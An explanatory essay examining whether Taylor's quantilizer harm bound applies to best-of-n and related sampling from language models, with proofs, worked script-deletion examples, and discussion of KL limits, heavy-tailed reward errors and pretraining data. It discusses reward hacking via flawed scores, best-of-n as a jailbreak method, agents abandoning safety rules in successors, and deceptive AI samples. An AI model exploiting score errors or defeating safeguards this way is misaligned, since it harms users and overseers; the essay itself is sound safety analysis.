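# Does the quantilizer safety guarantee carry over to choosing among language model samples?

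## What a quantilizer is and what its bound promises

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing an action when the available measure of success is incomplete. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by that measure and picks one at random from the top slice, such as the best 1%. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in a 2015–16 workshop paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", and proved a limit on the harm it can do. On average, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% does at most 100 times the harm that the trusted distribution would do by itself. For the top 10%, the factor is 10.

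A quantilizer needs a distribution of sensible human actions to start from, and nobody knows how to write one down. LessWrong's glossary entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design. Language models make it look more practical. They learn to imitate human writing, so their output is a ready candidate for the trusted distribution. Developers also already use best-of-n sampling, which means drawing many outputs from a model and keeping the one that scores best, and this looks much like quantilizing. Whether Taylor's guarantee applies to best-of-n sampling depends on exactly what it promises and what it assumes.

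### Why maximizing goes wrong

Taylor was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI. Taylor started from the standard model of an ideal agent, the expected utility maximizer, which takes whichever action has the highest expected score. Taylor's abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of such an agent trying to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. MIRI adds that a system meant to reduce cancer might do so by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness, because the people who wrote down the goal forgot to rule that out.

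The score in these stories may track what people want very well across ordinary actions. But strong optimization pushes the choice out of the range where score and goal go together, into one where they may be unrelated. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, calls this "extremal Goodhart", after Charles Goodhart, the economist who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. Weak optimization may show no sign of the problem, so a system can look fine for a long time and then fail abruptly when the search gets stronger.

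An older remedy is to satisfice, which means accepting any action whose expected score clears some threshold. MIRI points out that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since that can be a very effective way to clear a threshold. The threshold determines which actions are good enough, but not which of them the agent will take. A quantilizer chooses among the good-enough actions with probability proportional to how often the trusted source would have taken each one.

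### Prompts, samples and scores

To apply this to a language model, we need to describe its output as a probability distribution. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines a language model as a map from prompts, the text a user supplies, to probability distributions over responses. To sample is to draw one complete response according to the probabilities the model assigns for a given prompt. The distribution for that prompt is the base distribution, which candidates are drawn from before any selection.

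The score used for ranking often comes from a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical estimate of how good the response is. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses, each pair labeled with the response a person preferred. Sriraman and Block observe that it is not obvious that any true numerical quality exists behind these comparisons. A quantilizer does not require one, because it uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every score, or squaring them all if they are positive, does not change which outputs it selects. The score can also be a test result. Either kind is a proxy score, a stand-in for what people actually want.

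Suppose a company uses a language model to draft maintenance scripts, and a server runs them before anybody reads them. An automatic check scores each draft, say by how much disk space it frees in a trial. Almost all drafts are harmless, but one in 100,000 destroys data that the company needs, and the check does not test for this.

### The definition and the proof

Let P(a) be the probability of output a under the base distribution, and let 0 < q ≤ 1. The q-quantilizer ranks all possible outputs from highest to lowest score, with ties in any order, and adds up their base probabilities in that order until the total reaches q. Each output before the one that reaches q gets probability P(a)/q, the output that reaches q gets the remaining probability, and all later outputs get zero. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's rule this way.

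Suppose there are four outputs with base probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60, ordered from best score to worst, and q is 0.2. The quantilizer raises the probability of the best output from 0.05 to 0.25 and of the second from 0.10 to 0.50. The remaining 0.25 goes to the third, whose probability is unchanged, and the last, which was the most common, drops to zero. No output becomes more than 1/q, or five, times as likely as it was.

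That holds in general, and it is the heart of the matter. Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of output a. Then

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every output a.

The two sides are equal by definition for outputs inside the slice, and the left side is zero for outputs below it. The boundary output gets the probability left over after each output above it receives P(a)/q. The boundary output and those above it have a total base probability of at least q, so giving each of them P(a)/q would bring the total to at least one. The leftover share therefore cannot exceed the boundary output's own P(a)/q.

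Now attach to each output a harm c(a), a number that is zero or more and stands for whatever the score leaves out. Multiply both sides of the inequality by c(a) and add up over all outputs:

expected harm under Q = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ P(a)·c(a)/q = (1/q) × expected harm under P.

This is Taylor's bound. Its two-line proof does not use the score, so the bound holds for a mediocre score and even for one designed to rank the worst outputs first. We can apply the bound without knowing which outputs are harmful, as long as we know, or believe, that the base distribution does little harm on average.

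In the script example, suppose a destroyed database counts as a harm of 1 and everything else as 0. The expected harm of running a random draft is then one in 100,000, and the expected harm of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most one in 1,000. Suppose there are 10 million drafts, of which 100 destroy data. The top 1% by score is 100,000 drafts. In the worst case, all 100 destructive drafts are among them, and a random pick from that group is destructive once in 1,000 times. If the destructive drafts were spread evenly over the ranking, the rate would stay at one in 100,000. But the result may be close to the worst case here, because deleting a database frees a lot of disk space. A maximizer could do far worse, because it runs the best-scoring script every time, even if that script is destructive.

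A small experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows the same mechanism. An agent moves around a grid and collects reward from the tiles. One, two or four goal tiles are worth 0.9 each, while one corrupt tile displays a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns to maximize the reward it observes, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilizing agent observed about as much reward and earned much more true reward, though with much more variance. Its true reward also rose a lot when there was more than one goal tile, as one would expect, because an agent choosing at random among tiles that look good is less likely to land on the corrupt one when more of them are genuine. The random choice also brings variance, because it sometimes does land on the corrupt tile.

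The cap on probabilities covers every kind of output, including one that delegates the task to another system. MIRI uses this to answer the worry that a satisficer might delegate to a maximizer. If the base distribution almost never does so, a quantilizer rarely will either. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds a successor. Both points seem right. The agent has no motive to preserve the rule, and only the cap limits how often it abandons the rule, just as the cap limits any other act that is rare in the base distribution.

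### Why no other rule does better

Taylor proved that no rule with the same protection has a higher expected score than the quantilizer. If no output may become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution P, then each output a can have probability at most P(a)/q. The quantilizer gets the highest expected score within this limit because it gives the best-scoring output its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

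The reason to limit the ratio rather than something else is that it determines the worst case when only the average harm under the base distribution is known. For any rule, the worst case is that all the harm sits on the output whose probability the rule raises by the largest factor. The rule's expected harm is then the base distribution's multiplied by that factor. So a rule that makes some output 500 times likelier can do 500 times the base distribution's expected harm, however little it raises the probability of other outputs. A 1/500-quantilizer has the same worst case and scores at least as well.

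A quantilizer's protection comes from its randomness, so a rule that settles on a single output can do far more harm. Suppose a rule always returns one particular script, which the base distribution would produce once in a billion draws. If all the harm is on that script and the average harm under the base distribution is one unit, the rule does a billion units of damage every time. If the base distribution never produces the script, the damage has no limit, because no amount of harm there would affect the base average. Carey points out that this problem also applies to many methods that look like compromises. An algorithm may maximize a weighted sum of score and resemblance to human demonstrations, but if it ends by choosing the one action with the highest sum, an adversary can put all the harm on that action.

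Nobody arranges the harms of maintenance scripts with the selection rule in mind, but selecting by a flawed score can have a similar effect. It favors outputs that look better than they are, including harmful ones where harm raises the score. *Embedded Agency* accordingly treats the bound as a limit on disappointment, meaning how far the chosen output's true value falls short of its score. If the score is off by an average of e across the trusted distribution, the expected shortfall is at most e/q. It reaches that limit when all the overestimation lies in the top q fraction of the distribution.

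Sriraman and Block derive the same rule differently. They look for the distribution that maximizes expected proxy score minus a penalty on any probability above M times the base probability. The penalty per unit of excess is the highest score that any output can have. Moving a unit of probability from one output to another cannot gain more than that, so going above M times the base probability never improves the objective. This multiple therefore acts as a hard cap, and their solution is the base distribution restricted to its top 1/M by score, which is a quantilizer with q equal to 1/M. The match is a little surprising because they are concerned with the quality of answers under an imperfect reward model, not with catastrophic harm.

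Taylor also proposed a variant with "targeted impact". MIRI describes it as a way to get more of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional cost, by asking for low impact only within a restricted domain. The variant has not caught on. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post that otherwise builds closely on Taylor's paper, says its author could not see how the variant differed from ordinary quantilizing.

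### What the bound assumes about harm

The proof multiplied an inequality by c(a), which is valid only if c(a) is never negative. This means assuming that whatever the score overlooks can make an output worse than it looks but never better. Carey examined the case without that restriction, where an output's true performance is its proxy score plus a hidden value that can be positive or negative. The only thing known about the hidden value is that it averages at least −k over the human demonstrations. The rationale is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions has to show it in the demonstrations. The strength of a quantilizer's guarantee then depends on how widely the hidden value can range.

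Suppose first that hidden value has a ceiling b and no floor, so that an output can be much worse than it looks but only a little better. A q-quantilizer then guarantees an expected performance of at least

its expected score − k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

With b at zero, this is Taylor's bound, and Carey shows that no other strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with a suitable q. The suitable q may be 1, which is plain imitation. Going from the top 10% to the top 1% adds 90k to the possible loss, so it improves the guarantee only if it raises the score by more than 90k. The last term accounts for hidden benefits, and it can be large. The base distribution can look harmless only because its losses and gains cancel, and selection can keep the losses and discard the gains. Suppose every draft outside the top 1% has an unscored benefit of 1 unit, such as clear comments, and hidden value averages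 zero over all drafts. The top 1% would then have an average hidden value of −99.

Quantilizing loses its advantage if outputs can be worse than they look by at most b but better than they look without limit. A quantilizer never selects some of the base distribution's outputs, and the adversary can give those a huge hidden benefit. Every output it does select can then carry the full hidden loss of b while the average loss over the base distribution stays within k. A maximizer faces the same loss of b and has a higher score, so it is better than a quantilizer. Plain imitation guarantees an average hidden loss of at most k. Carey proves that the worst case of any other strategy is a weighted average of what maximizing and imitation can guarantee, so it cannot beat the better of the two.

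If hidden losses and hidden gains can both be arbitrarily large, only imitating the demonstrators has any guarantee. Every other strategy must choose some output more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. An adversary can give the first a large hidden loss and the second a large hidden gain, sized to cancel at the demonstrators' frequencies. They don't cancel at the strategy's frequencies, so the adversary can make the strategy perform arbitrarily badly by scaling both up. In theory, mild selection therefore fails as completely as strong selection, though in Carey's own experiments quantilizers did best on a task where the theorems give no guarantee.

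The quantilizer's guarantee suits narrow tasks, where the worst a good-looking output can do is break something. A cleanup script, for example, can do little good that the check misses, and the harm it can do is limited because the data on the server has finite value. Taylor's bound holds under these conditions and is useful, since a maximizer risks the whole database on every run, while the quantilizer risks one thousandth of it on average. Advice to a government or a research plan, however, can do great good or great damage through consequences that no score measures. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

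### What a bound on the average leaves open

The usefulness of the factor of 100 depends on the average damage it multiplies, which must at least be finite. Suppose one output in ten does 10 units of damage, one in a hundred does 100, one in a thousand does 1,000, and so on without end. Each tier adds one unit to the average, so the average is infinite and the bound limits nothing. The proof doesn't require a limit on the damage from any single output, which can be arbitrarily large as long as such outputs are rare enough to keep the average finite. This condition is sometimes mistaken for a stronger one. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* wrote that the guarantee disappears unless there is an upper limit on the hidden cost of each action, and the post's author agreed and doubted that useful limits exist.

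The average also has to be smaller than intuition suggests. A contractor whose scripts destroy a database once in 1,000 jobs may be tolerable, but a 0.01-quantilizer built on that contractor's habits has a ceiling of one in 10. The original rate of one in 100,000 is low enough for a 0.01-quantilizer but not for a much stronger one. At q = 0.00001 the ceiling reaches certainty, because the top slice is no larger than the set of destructive drafts and could consist entirely of them.

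A small average cost can include a rare disaster, so the average is the wrong measure if that disaster would ruin the company. Suppose every draft script in one base distribution wastes 10 dollars of computing time. In a second distribution, one draft in 100,000 wipes out data worth a million dollars and the rest cost nothing, so the average is also 10 dollars. The bound for a 0.01-quantilizer is 1,000 dollars in both cases. Selection cannot make the drafts in the first distribution any worse, so the true cost there stays at 10 dollars. In the second, the chance of losing a million dollars may rise to one in 1,000.

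Counting ruin as the harm, 1 if it happens and 0 if not, partly fixes this. The theorem then limits the probability of ruin to 1/q times its probability under the base distribution. Ruin can still happen on the first run unless the base distribution never produces it. The limit also applies only to a single choice, and Taylor warned that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Using the bound also requires an estimate of the base rate, which is hard to get for rare harms. To show with 95% confidence that at most one draft in 100,000 destroys data, the company would have to run about 300,000 drafts in a sandbox without any losses. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 drafts would most likely find no losses, but the real ceiling for the 0.01-quantilizer would be one in 100 instead of one in 1,000. The mistake would not show up in the scores. *Embedded Agency* calls quantilization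 a risky approach for this reason, since lowering q keeps appearing to improve performance until the failure occurs.

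## Best-of-n sampling as an approximate quantilizer

To build an exact quantilizer, a developer has to know where the top 1% begins. Nobody can list all the outputs a language model might produce, and the score that marks the top 1% differs from prompt to prompt. Best-of-n sampling doesn't require knowing that score, and the best of 100 outputs usually comes from the top 1% or close to it. It only approximates a quantilizer, because the winner sometimes falls below the top 1% and otherwise tends to come from the upper end of it. Still, the expected harm of best-of-n sampling is at most n times that of a single draw, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

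### The exact distribution

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the probability that best-of-n sampling returns a given output y. Assume that no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n independent draws scores no higher than y only if all n of them do, which has probability F(y)^n. It scores strictly lower than y with probability F⁻(y)^n. The difference is the probability that the best draw is y itself:

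best-of-n probability of y = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

To get from here to a bound, recall that for any two numbers a and b,

a^n − b^n = (a − b) · (a^(n−1) + a^(n−2)·b + … + b^(n−1)).

Put F(y) for a and F⁻(y) for b. The first bracket is then P(y), the base probability of y. The second has n terms, none of them larger than 1. Therefore

best-of-n probability of y ≤ n · P(y).

Selecting the best of n samples can raise the probability of any output by at most a factor of n. This density ratio bound is the quantilizer's inequality with n in place of 1/q, so the rest of Taylor's proof applies unchanged.

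The four outputs in the earlier example have base probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60, ordered from best score to worst. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 gave them probabilities of 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 and 0. Best-of-5 gives them about 0.23, 0.33, 0.37 and 0.08. The best output becomes about 4.5 times as likely as it was, a little below the limit of five. The worst output is still possible because all five draws can land on it.

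Real language models spread their probability over a vast number of texts, each very unlikely, so best-of-n sampling multiplies an output's probability by very nearly n·u^(n−1), where u is the output's percentile in the score ranking, written as a fraction. For best-of-100, this factor is close to 100 at the very top, 61 at the 99.5th percentile and 37 at the 99th. It falls below 1 at about the 95.5th percentile, so outputs below that point are less likely than they would be in a single sample. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the factor is 100 above the 99th percentile and zero below it.

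### A proof that covers any way of choosing

A shorter argument does not need the formula. Each draw is y with probability P(y), so the probability that y appears among the n draws is at most n·P(y). Best-of-n sampling returns one of those draws, so it returns y with probability at most n·P(y), and the same bound holds for any other way of choosing among them.

The argument also applies directly to harm. Harms are never negative, so the script the company keeps cannot do more harm than all n scripts it drew combined. The average total is n times the base average, so running one script picked from 100 does, on average, at most 100 times the harm of running a single script drawn at random from the model.

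The bound doesn't depend on the score, so it holds whether a reward model, a person or an adversary makes the choice, and however ties are broken. The draws don't have to be independent, as long as each one taken alone follows the base distribution. The bound also covers sets of outputs, so it depends only on the total probability of the destructive drafts, whether they are copies of one script or thousands of trivial variants of it.

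The argument applies only if the chooser returns one of the draws unchanged. A system that merges the two best drafts, or asks the model to improve the winner, can produce text that the base distribution would almost never produce.

Attackers do choose among model samples in practice. Beirami and colleagues warn that best-of-n with an adversarial score is an effective way to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Suppose the model gives a forbidden answer once in 10,000 draws. An attacker who can draw only ten times succeeds in at most one of 1,000 attempts, however they score the answers. With 10,000 draws, the upper bound rises to 100% and gives no protection, and the attacker actually succeeds about 63% of the time.

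Sriraman and Block use the same density ratio bound to limit how often a reward model ranks the worse of two outputs higher, whereas Taylor uses it to limit harm. Suppose the reward model is wrong about one in 1,000 pairs of random outputs. If one output in each pair is instead the winner of best-of-100, the reward model is wrong about at most one pair in ten.

### How much of the limit selection uses up

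Whether the harm comes anywhere near n times the base rate depends on how the score treats harmful outputs. Let p be the share of harmful outputs in the base distribution, and suppose that the draws are independent. If every harmful output outscores every harmless one, best-of-n returns a harmful output whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the script example, p is one in 100,000. With n = 100, the formula gives 0.0009995, just under the limit of 0.001. The true rate falls well below the limit only when n·p is no longer small. At p = 1% and n = 100, the limit is 100% and the true rate is 63%.

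If the score is unrelated to harm, the rate stays at p no matter how many drafts the company draws, because a harmful draft is as likely to win as any other. If the score ranks every harmful draft below every harmless one, the rate falls to p^n, because a harmful draft can win only when all n drafts are harmful.

Many harms will fall between these cases. For example, a destructive script that scores at the 90th percentile is about 300 times less likely to come out of best-of-100 than out of a single sample, because a harmless draft almost always scores higher. The dangerous outputs are those whose harm helps raise their score to the very top. A developer who can't tell which kind of harm a score leaves out has to plan for harm becoming up to n times more likely.

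### Best-of-100 against an exact 0.01-quantilizer

Best-of-100 and the exact quantilizer both multiply expected harm by at most 100, but the quantilizer's chosen output has a higher average percentile. This average is also the chance that the chosen output outscores a fresh draw from the base model. Beirami and colleagues explain why best-of-n wins this comparison at most n/(n+1) of the time. The fresh draw and the n candidates are all equally likely to be the best, and n of these n + 1 outputs belong to best-of-n. For n = 100, the average percentile is 99.0. The exact quantilizer picks evenly from the 99th percentile to the 100th, so it averages 99.5. Best-of-100 picks from the top 1% only when at least one of its draws lands there, which happens 63% of the time.

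A difference of half a percentile point in average rank corresponds to about a factor of two in risk. A quantilizer that averages the 99.0th percentile has q = 2/101 and a ratio bound of 50.5, so best-of-100 has the same average rank with nearly twice the worst-case harm. The factor is close to two for any large n, because the matching quantilizer has a bound of (n + 1)/2. The added risk is modest given that best-of-n needs no knowledge of the score distribution.

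An exact quantilizer is fairly easy to run if the developer does have that knowledge. Beirami and colleagues analyze a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which draws outputs one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a single draw reaches the threshold with probability w, the procedure makes every output at or above it exactly 1/w times as likely and never returns any below it. With the threshold at the top 1%, this is a 0.01-quantilizer, and it takes 100 draws on average, as many as best-of-100.

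The fraction of draws that reach the threshold varies by prompt. It may be one in 100 on easy prompts and only one in 100,000 on a hard prompt, where the harm can then be 100,000 times the base level. The developer would see only that the program ran for longer. If the program instead gives up after 500 draws and returns nothing, the harm cannot exceed 500 times the base level. Best-of-n sets this limit in advance, at n draws for every prompt.

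### Spending more computation without more risk

In best-of-n sampling, n is both the number of samples drawn and the limit on how many times more likely an output can become than it is under the model. A company that draws 10,000 samples must therefore accept a limit of 10,000. It can set the two separately by drawing N outputs and picking one at random from the k with the highest scores. Each candidate then has at most a 1/k chance of being picked. If the model produces y with probability P(y), the expected number of copies of y among the N draws is N·P(y), so the probability of returning y is at most N/k times P(y).

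Sriraman and Block propose this procedure as a practical version of their capped rule. To keep the ratio within M, they pick at random from the top N/M candidates, rounded up. In the following figures, the bound stays at 100 and the number of draws varies.

| Method | Ratio bound | Average percentile | Chance of landing in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 100 | 99.01 | 63% |
| Random pick from the best 10 of 1,000 | 100 | 99.45 | 88% |
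| Random pick from the best 100 of 10,000 | 100 | 99.50 | 96% |
| Exact 0.01-quantilizer | 100 | 99.50 | 100% |

Sriraman and Block prove that the average percentile, written as a fraction, is within 1/N of the exact quantilizer's, which fits these numbers. They also claim that the total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that the two methods give to any set of outputs, is at most 1/N, but this cannot be right. With N = M = 100, their procedure is best-of-100, which misses the top 1% in 37% of cases, while the exact quantilizer never does.

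Extra drafts soon add little quality. Going from 100 drafts to 1,000 raises the average rank of the best one by less than one percentile point, and the next 9,000 add almost nothing. Extra drafts are more useful for lowering the risk. Picking at random from the best 19 of 1,000 gives about the same average rank as best-of-100, but lowers the ratio bound from 100 to 53.

Another variant keeps n fixed and softens the choice. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines it as follows. Draw n outputs, then return output i with probability

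exp(rᵢ/λ) / (exp(r₁/λ) + … + exp(rₙ/λ)),

where rᵢ is its score and λ, the temperature, is a positive number. As λ approaches zero, the best candidate gets all the probability and the method turns into ordinary best-of-n. As λ grows, the choice among the candidates becomes even, which amounts to a single draw from the base model.

The argument for top-k selection gives a ratio bound here too. If no candidate can ever have more than a probability m of being returned, the ratio is at most n·m. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1. A candidate's probability is highest when it scores 1 and all the others score 0, so the ratio is at most

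n · e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + n − 1).

For n = 100, this bound is 60 at λ = 0.2 and about 7 at λ = 0.5. It never exceeds e^(1/λ), however large n becomes, so setting the temperature is also a way to limit risk while drawing more samples. But unlike a quantilizer's protection, this one depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. If scores have no upper limit, as is usual for reward models, the only remaining bound is n.

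The paper focuses on how soft best-of-n approaches a "tilted" distribution as n grows. This distribution multiplies each output's base probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The gap between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The tilted distribution has the highest expected score for a given KL divergence, the usual measure of how far a model has moved from its base.

### Why a KL figure does not carry the guarantee

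The KL divergence of a new distribution π from the base distribution P is

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/P(y)),

the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the outputs of the new distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling, many papers have used the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL formula, log n − (n−1)/n, comes from the continuous case above, by averaging the logarithm of n·u^(n−1) over the percentiles of the winning samples. Researchers treated it as exact until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher score. For any n, selection can at most double the probability of 1, by returning it every time. The true KL therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 for n = 100 and grows without limit.

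Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gave a second proof and showed that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible outputs, each with its own score, and the scores are spread continuously. The formula is close enough for long texts. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no output has a base probability above δ. The error can be large for prompts with one obvious reply, and in their test with "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already loose at around 20 samples. The ratio bound of n is loose in the same situations, because an output with a base probability of one half can at most double in probability, however large n is.

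By this formula, best-of-100 is 3.6 nats from its base, and an exact 0.01-quantilizer is log 100, or 4.6 nats, away. Best-of-100 therefore looks milder by KL, although both methods have a worst-case factor of 100. A quantilizer that is also 3.6 nats from the base has q = 0.027 and an average percentile of 98.7, against 99.0 for best-of-100. Beirami and colleagues conclude from comparisons of this kind that best-of-n makes the better trade-off. But the 0.027-quantilizer has a worst-case factor of 37 instead of 100, so someone who cares about rare disasters should prefer it, even though judging by KL favors best-of-n.

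For other ways of changing a model the disagreement can be enormous. Imagine a model that behaves exactly like its base most of the time and otherwise takes one particular harmful action, which the base takes once in a million draws. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the KL for such a mixture. If the model takes the action a fraction α of the time, and α is far larger than the base rate p, the main term is

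α · log(α/p).

A model with a KL of 3.6 nats can take the one-in-a-million action about 30% of the time. Best-of-100 has the same KL but can take it at most once in 10,000 times. For a one-in-a-trillion action, the limit for best-of-100 drops to one in 10 billion, while a model with a KL of 3.6 nats can still take the action about 15% of the time.

A KL limit is so permissive because KL depends only on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Making an action a million times more likely adds about 14 nats when the model takes that action and almost nothing when it doesn't. To hold the one-in-a-million action to one in 10,000, the limit would have to be about 0.00036 nats, a ten-thousandth of best-of-100's own KL divergence.

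### Heavy-tailed errors

The example so far assumes a model that takes the harmful action for no reason. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), however, developers train the model to pursue a high reward-model score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the base model. Kwa and colleagues found that whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward model depends on how common extreme errors are.

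A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose that the reward model's error on the base model's outputs exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. If the trained model produces such outputs 1% of the time, its average score rises by at least 10 points. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2. If it instead produces outputs with errors above one million once in 100,000 times, the score also rises by at least 10 points, but the KL is only 0.0003 nats. Outputs even further into the tail can raise the score by any amount with a KL arbitrarily close to zero and no improvement in what people want. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The density ratio does reflect the danger, since it rises from 10 million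 in the first case to 10 trillion in the second.

This proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training will find them. They tested two open reward models on random text and, for the larger one, on text from a chat model, and most of the results looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. If the errors are light-tailed and also independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty makes the outputs better without limit. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably violate the independence assumption, so light tails are reassuring but don't guarantee this improvement.

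One of their theorems applies to quantilizers because it covers choosing at random among outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. If the errors in the score are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true quality of the chosen outputs falls back to that of the base model as the threshold rises, because nearly all the top scores result from errors. A very selective quantilizer would then be no better or worse on average than a random draw from the base model. This is compatible with Taylor's bound, which limits harm but doesn't guarantee any benefit.

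*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with a stricter measure, the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α. For α above 1, it averages a power of the density ratio rather than its logarithm, so large ratios count for more. It becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and the logarithm of the largest density ratio, the quantity that Taylor's bound limits, as α goes to infinity. Mroueh had already derived an upper bound on this divergence for best-of-n at every order. For n = 100, the bound rises from 3.6 nats at order 1 to 3.9 at order 2 and approaches log 100, or 4.6, as α goes to infinity. These figures are close together because best-of-n cannot concentrate its whole departure from the base on a few very rare outputs.

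Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence of any order α > 1 rules out unlimited score inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. They also derive the best policy under such a limit. It gives zero probability to outputs that score below a threshold t, and multiplies the base probability of each output above it by a factor proportional to (r − t)^(1/(α−1)), where r is the output's score. As α grows, the exponent goes to zero and the factor becomes the same for every output above the threshold, so the policy approaches a quantilizer. Under a KL limit, the best policy is the tilted distribution.

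For best-of-n, they show that the gain in average score grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail, and they conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. With θ = 1/2, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises this bound about fourfold, whereas the ratio bound alone would allow a hundredfold increase. But the theorem bounds only the proxy score, so it does not limit harms that the score ignores. It also does not cover tails as heavy as 1/t³, whereas the ratio bound needs only a finite average.

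In their impact statement, Beirami and colleagues suggest that their KL result may help risk managers guarantee that a deployed model "does not drift too far from a safe reference policy". For rare harms, a bound on the density ratio is a better basis for such a guarantee, and best-of-n provides that bound without any measurement. In either case, the base model must itself be safe.

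## Whether a pretrained text distribution is safe in the required sense

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, mostly from the web and mostly written by people. The harm in Taylor's bound comes from using an output, and text can be harmful to use even if it looks harmless, as nearly all of this text does. For example, a harmless-looking script on a web page can wipe a disk when a server runs it.

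### Harmless to read, harmless to act on, or careful

A corpus can be safe in one sense but not in another. "Safe" could mean that the text is harmless to read, that it is harmless to act on, or that it shows what a careful person would do in the situation at hand.

Efforts to clean up training data mostly address harm to readers. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages by intent, labeling a page toxic if it promotes something harmful and topical if it only discusses it. In large web corpora, 2.1–4.1% of the content was toxic and 3.4–10.6% was topical. The topical category includes a history of American riots, which may upset readers but hurts nobody when acted on. It also includes a tutorial on ethical hacking, and a reader who tries it out on somebody else's network may be committing a crime.

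A forum answer that recommends emptying the log folder contains nothing toxic, and on most servers it is good advice. But if a company keeps its only audit records in that folder, following the advice destroys them. The person who wrote the answer may have been careful but had a different server in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that whether a piece of data is harmful depends on context, so a filter that checks only the text cannot determine whether it is harmful.

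How often people write about an action also differs from how often they do it. An administrator who loses a database may write a long post about it, while thousands of uneventful backups go unrecorded. The bias is stronger in fiction, because a story in which a new computer system works as planned is rarely interesting. A model that perfectly reproduces the frequencies in text can therefore be a very inaccurate model of how often people take each action.

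Taylor's bound requires outputs that are, on average, harmless to act on for the given prompt and purpose. Careful behavior is evidence of this because we have some idea how often careful people cause accidents, such as how often careful administrators destroy databases. A model that truly behaved like those administrators would have a roughly known accident rate, but we have no such record for web text.

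A model can produce harmful output even if every item in its training corpus is harmless. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that they produced unsafe images even when every image caught by the safety filter had been excluded from the training data, apparently by combining elements of safe images. With SafeCLIP, a text encoder meant to be safer, the rate of unsafe images was still 9.6%. Similarly, a command that lists old files and a command that deletes whatever it receives are both fine in a tutorial, but a script that combines them may delete the wrong files.

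### Jermyn's argument and the replies

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Adam Jermyn, 2022) examines what happens when a language model supplies the base distribution. Jermyn's sample prompt is a description of a good person who wants to accomplish some task, followed by a request for that person's plan. The output will probably be something a good person would write, but it might be the plan of someone who wrongly believes they are good, since that person fits the prompt just as well.

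A single sample is about as safe and as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution. To get more out of the model, the developer can add to the prompt that the person is extremely capable, but the outputs then resemble those of ordinary people less. For example, the model might write as a biologist whose beneficial invention also happens to make engineered pandemics easier.

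The developer can also draw many samples and keep the best. According to Jermyn, this yields the work of biologists so able that they probably do not exist, or of the same biologist having the best insight of a lifetime. It may also yield the work of a deceptive AI posing as a capable and good biologist, because the rarer the samples, the more likely it is that some come from a non-human character. Jermyn did not see how to avoid this and concluded that quantilizing offers little advantage over the underlying model, because quantilizing is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful.

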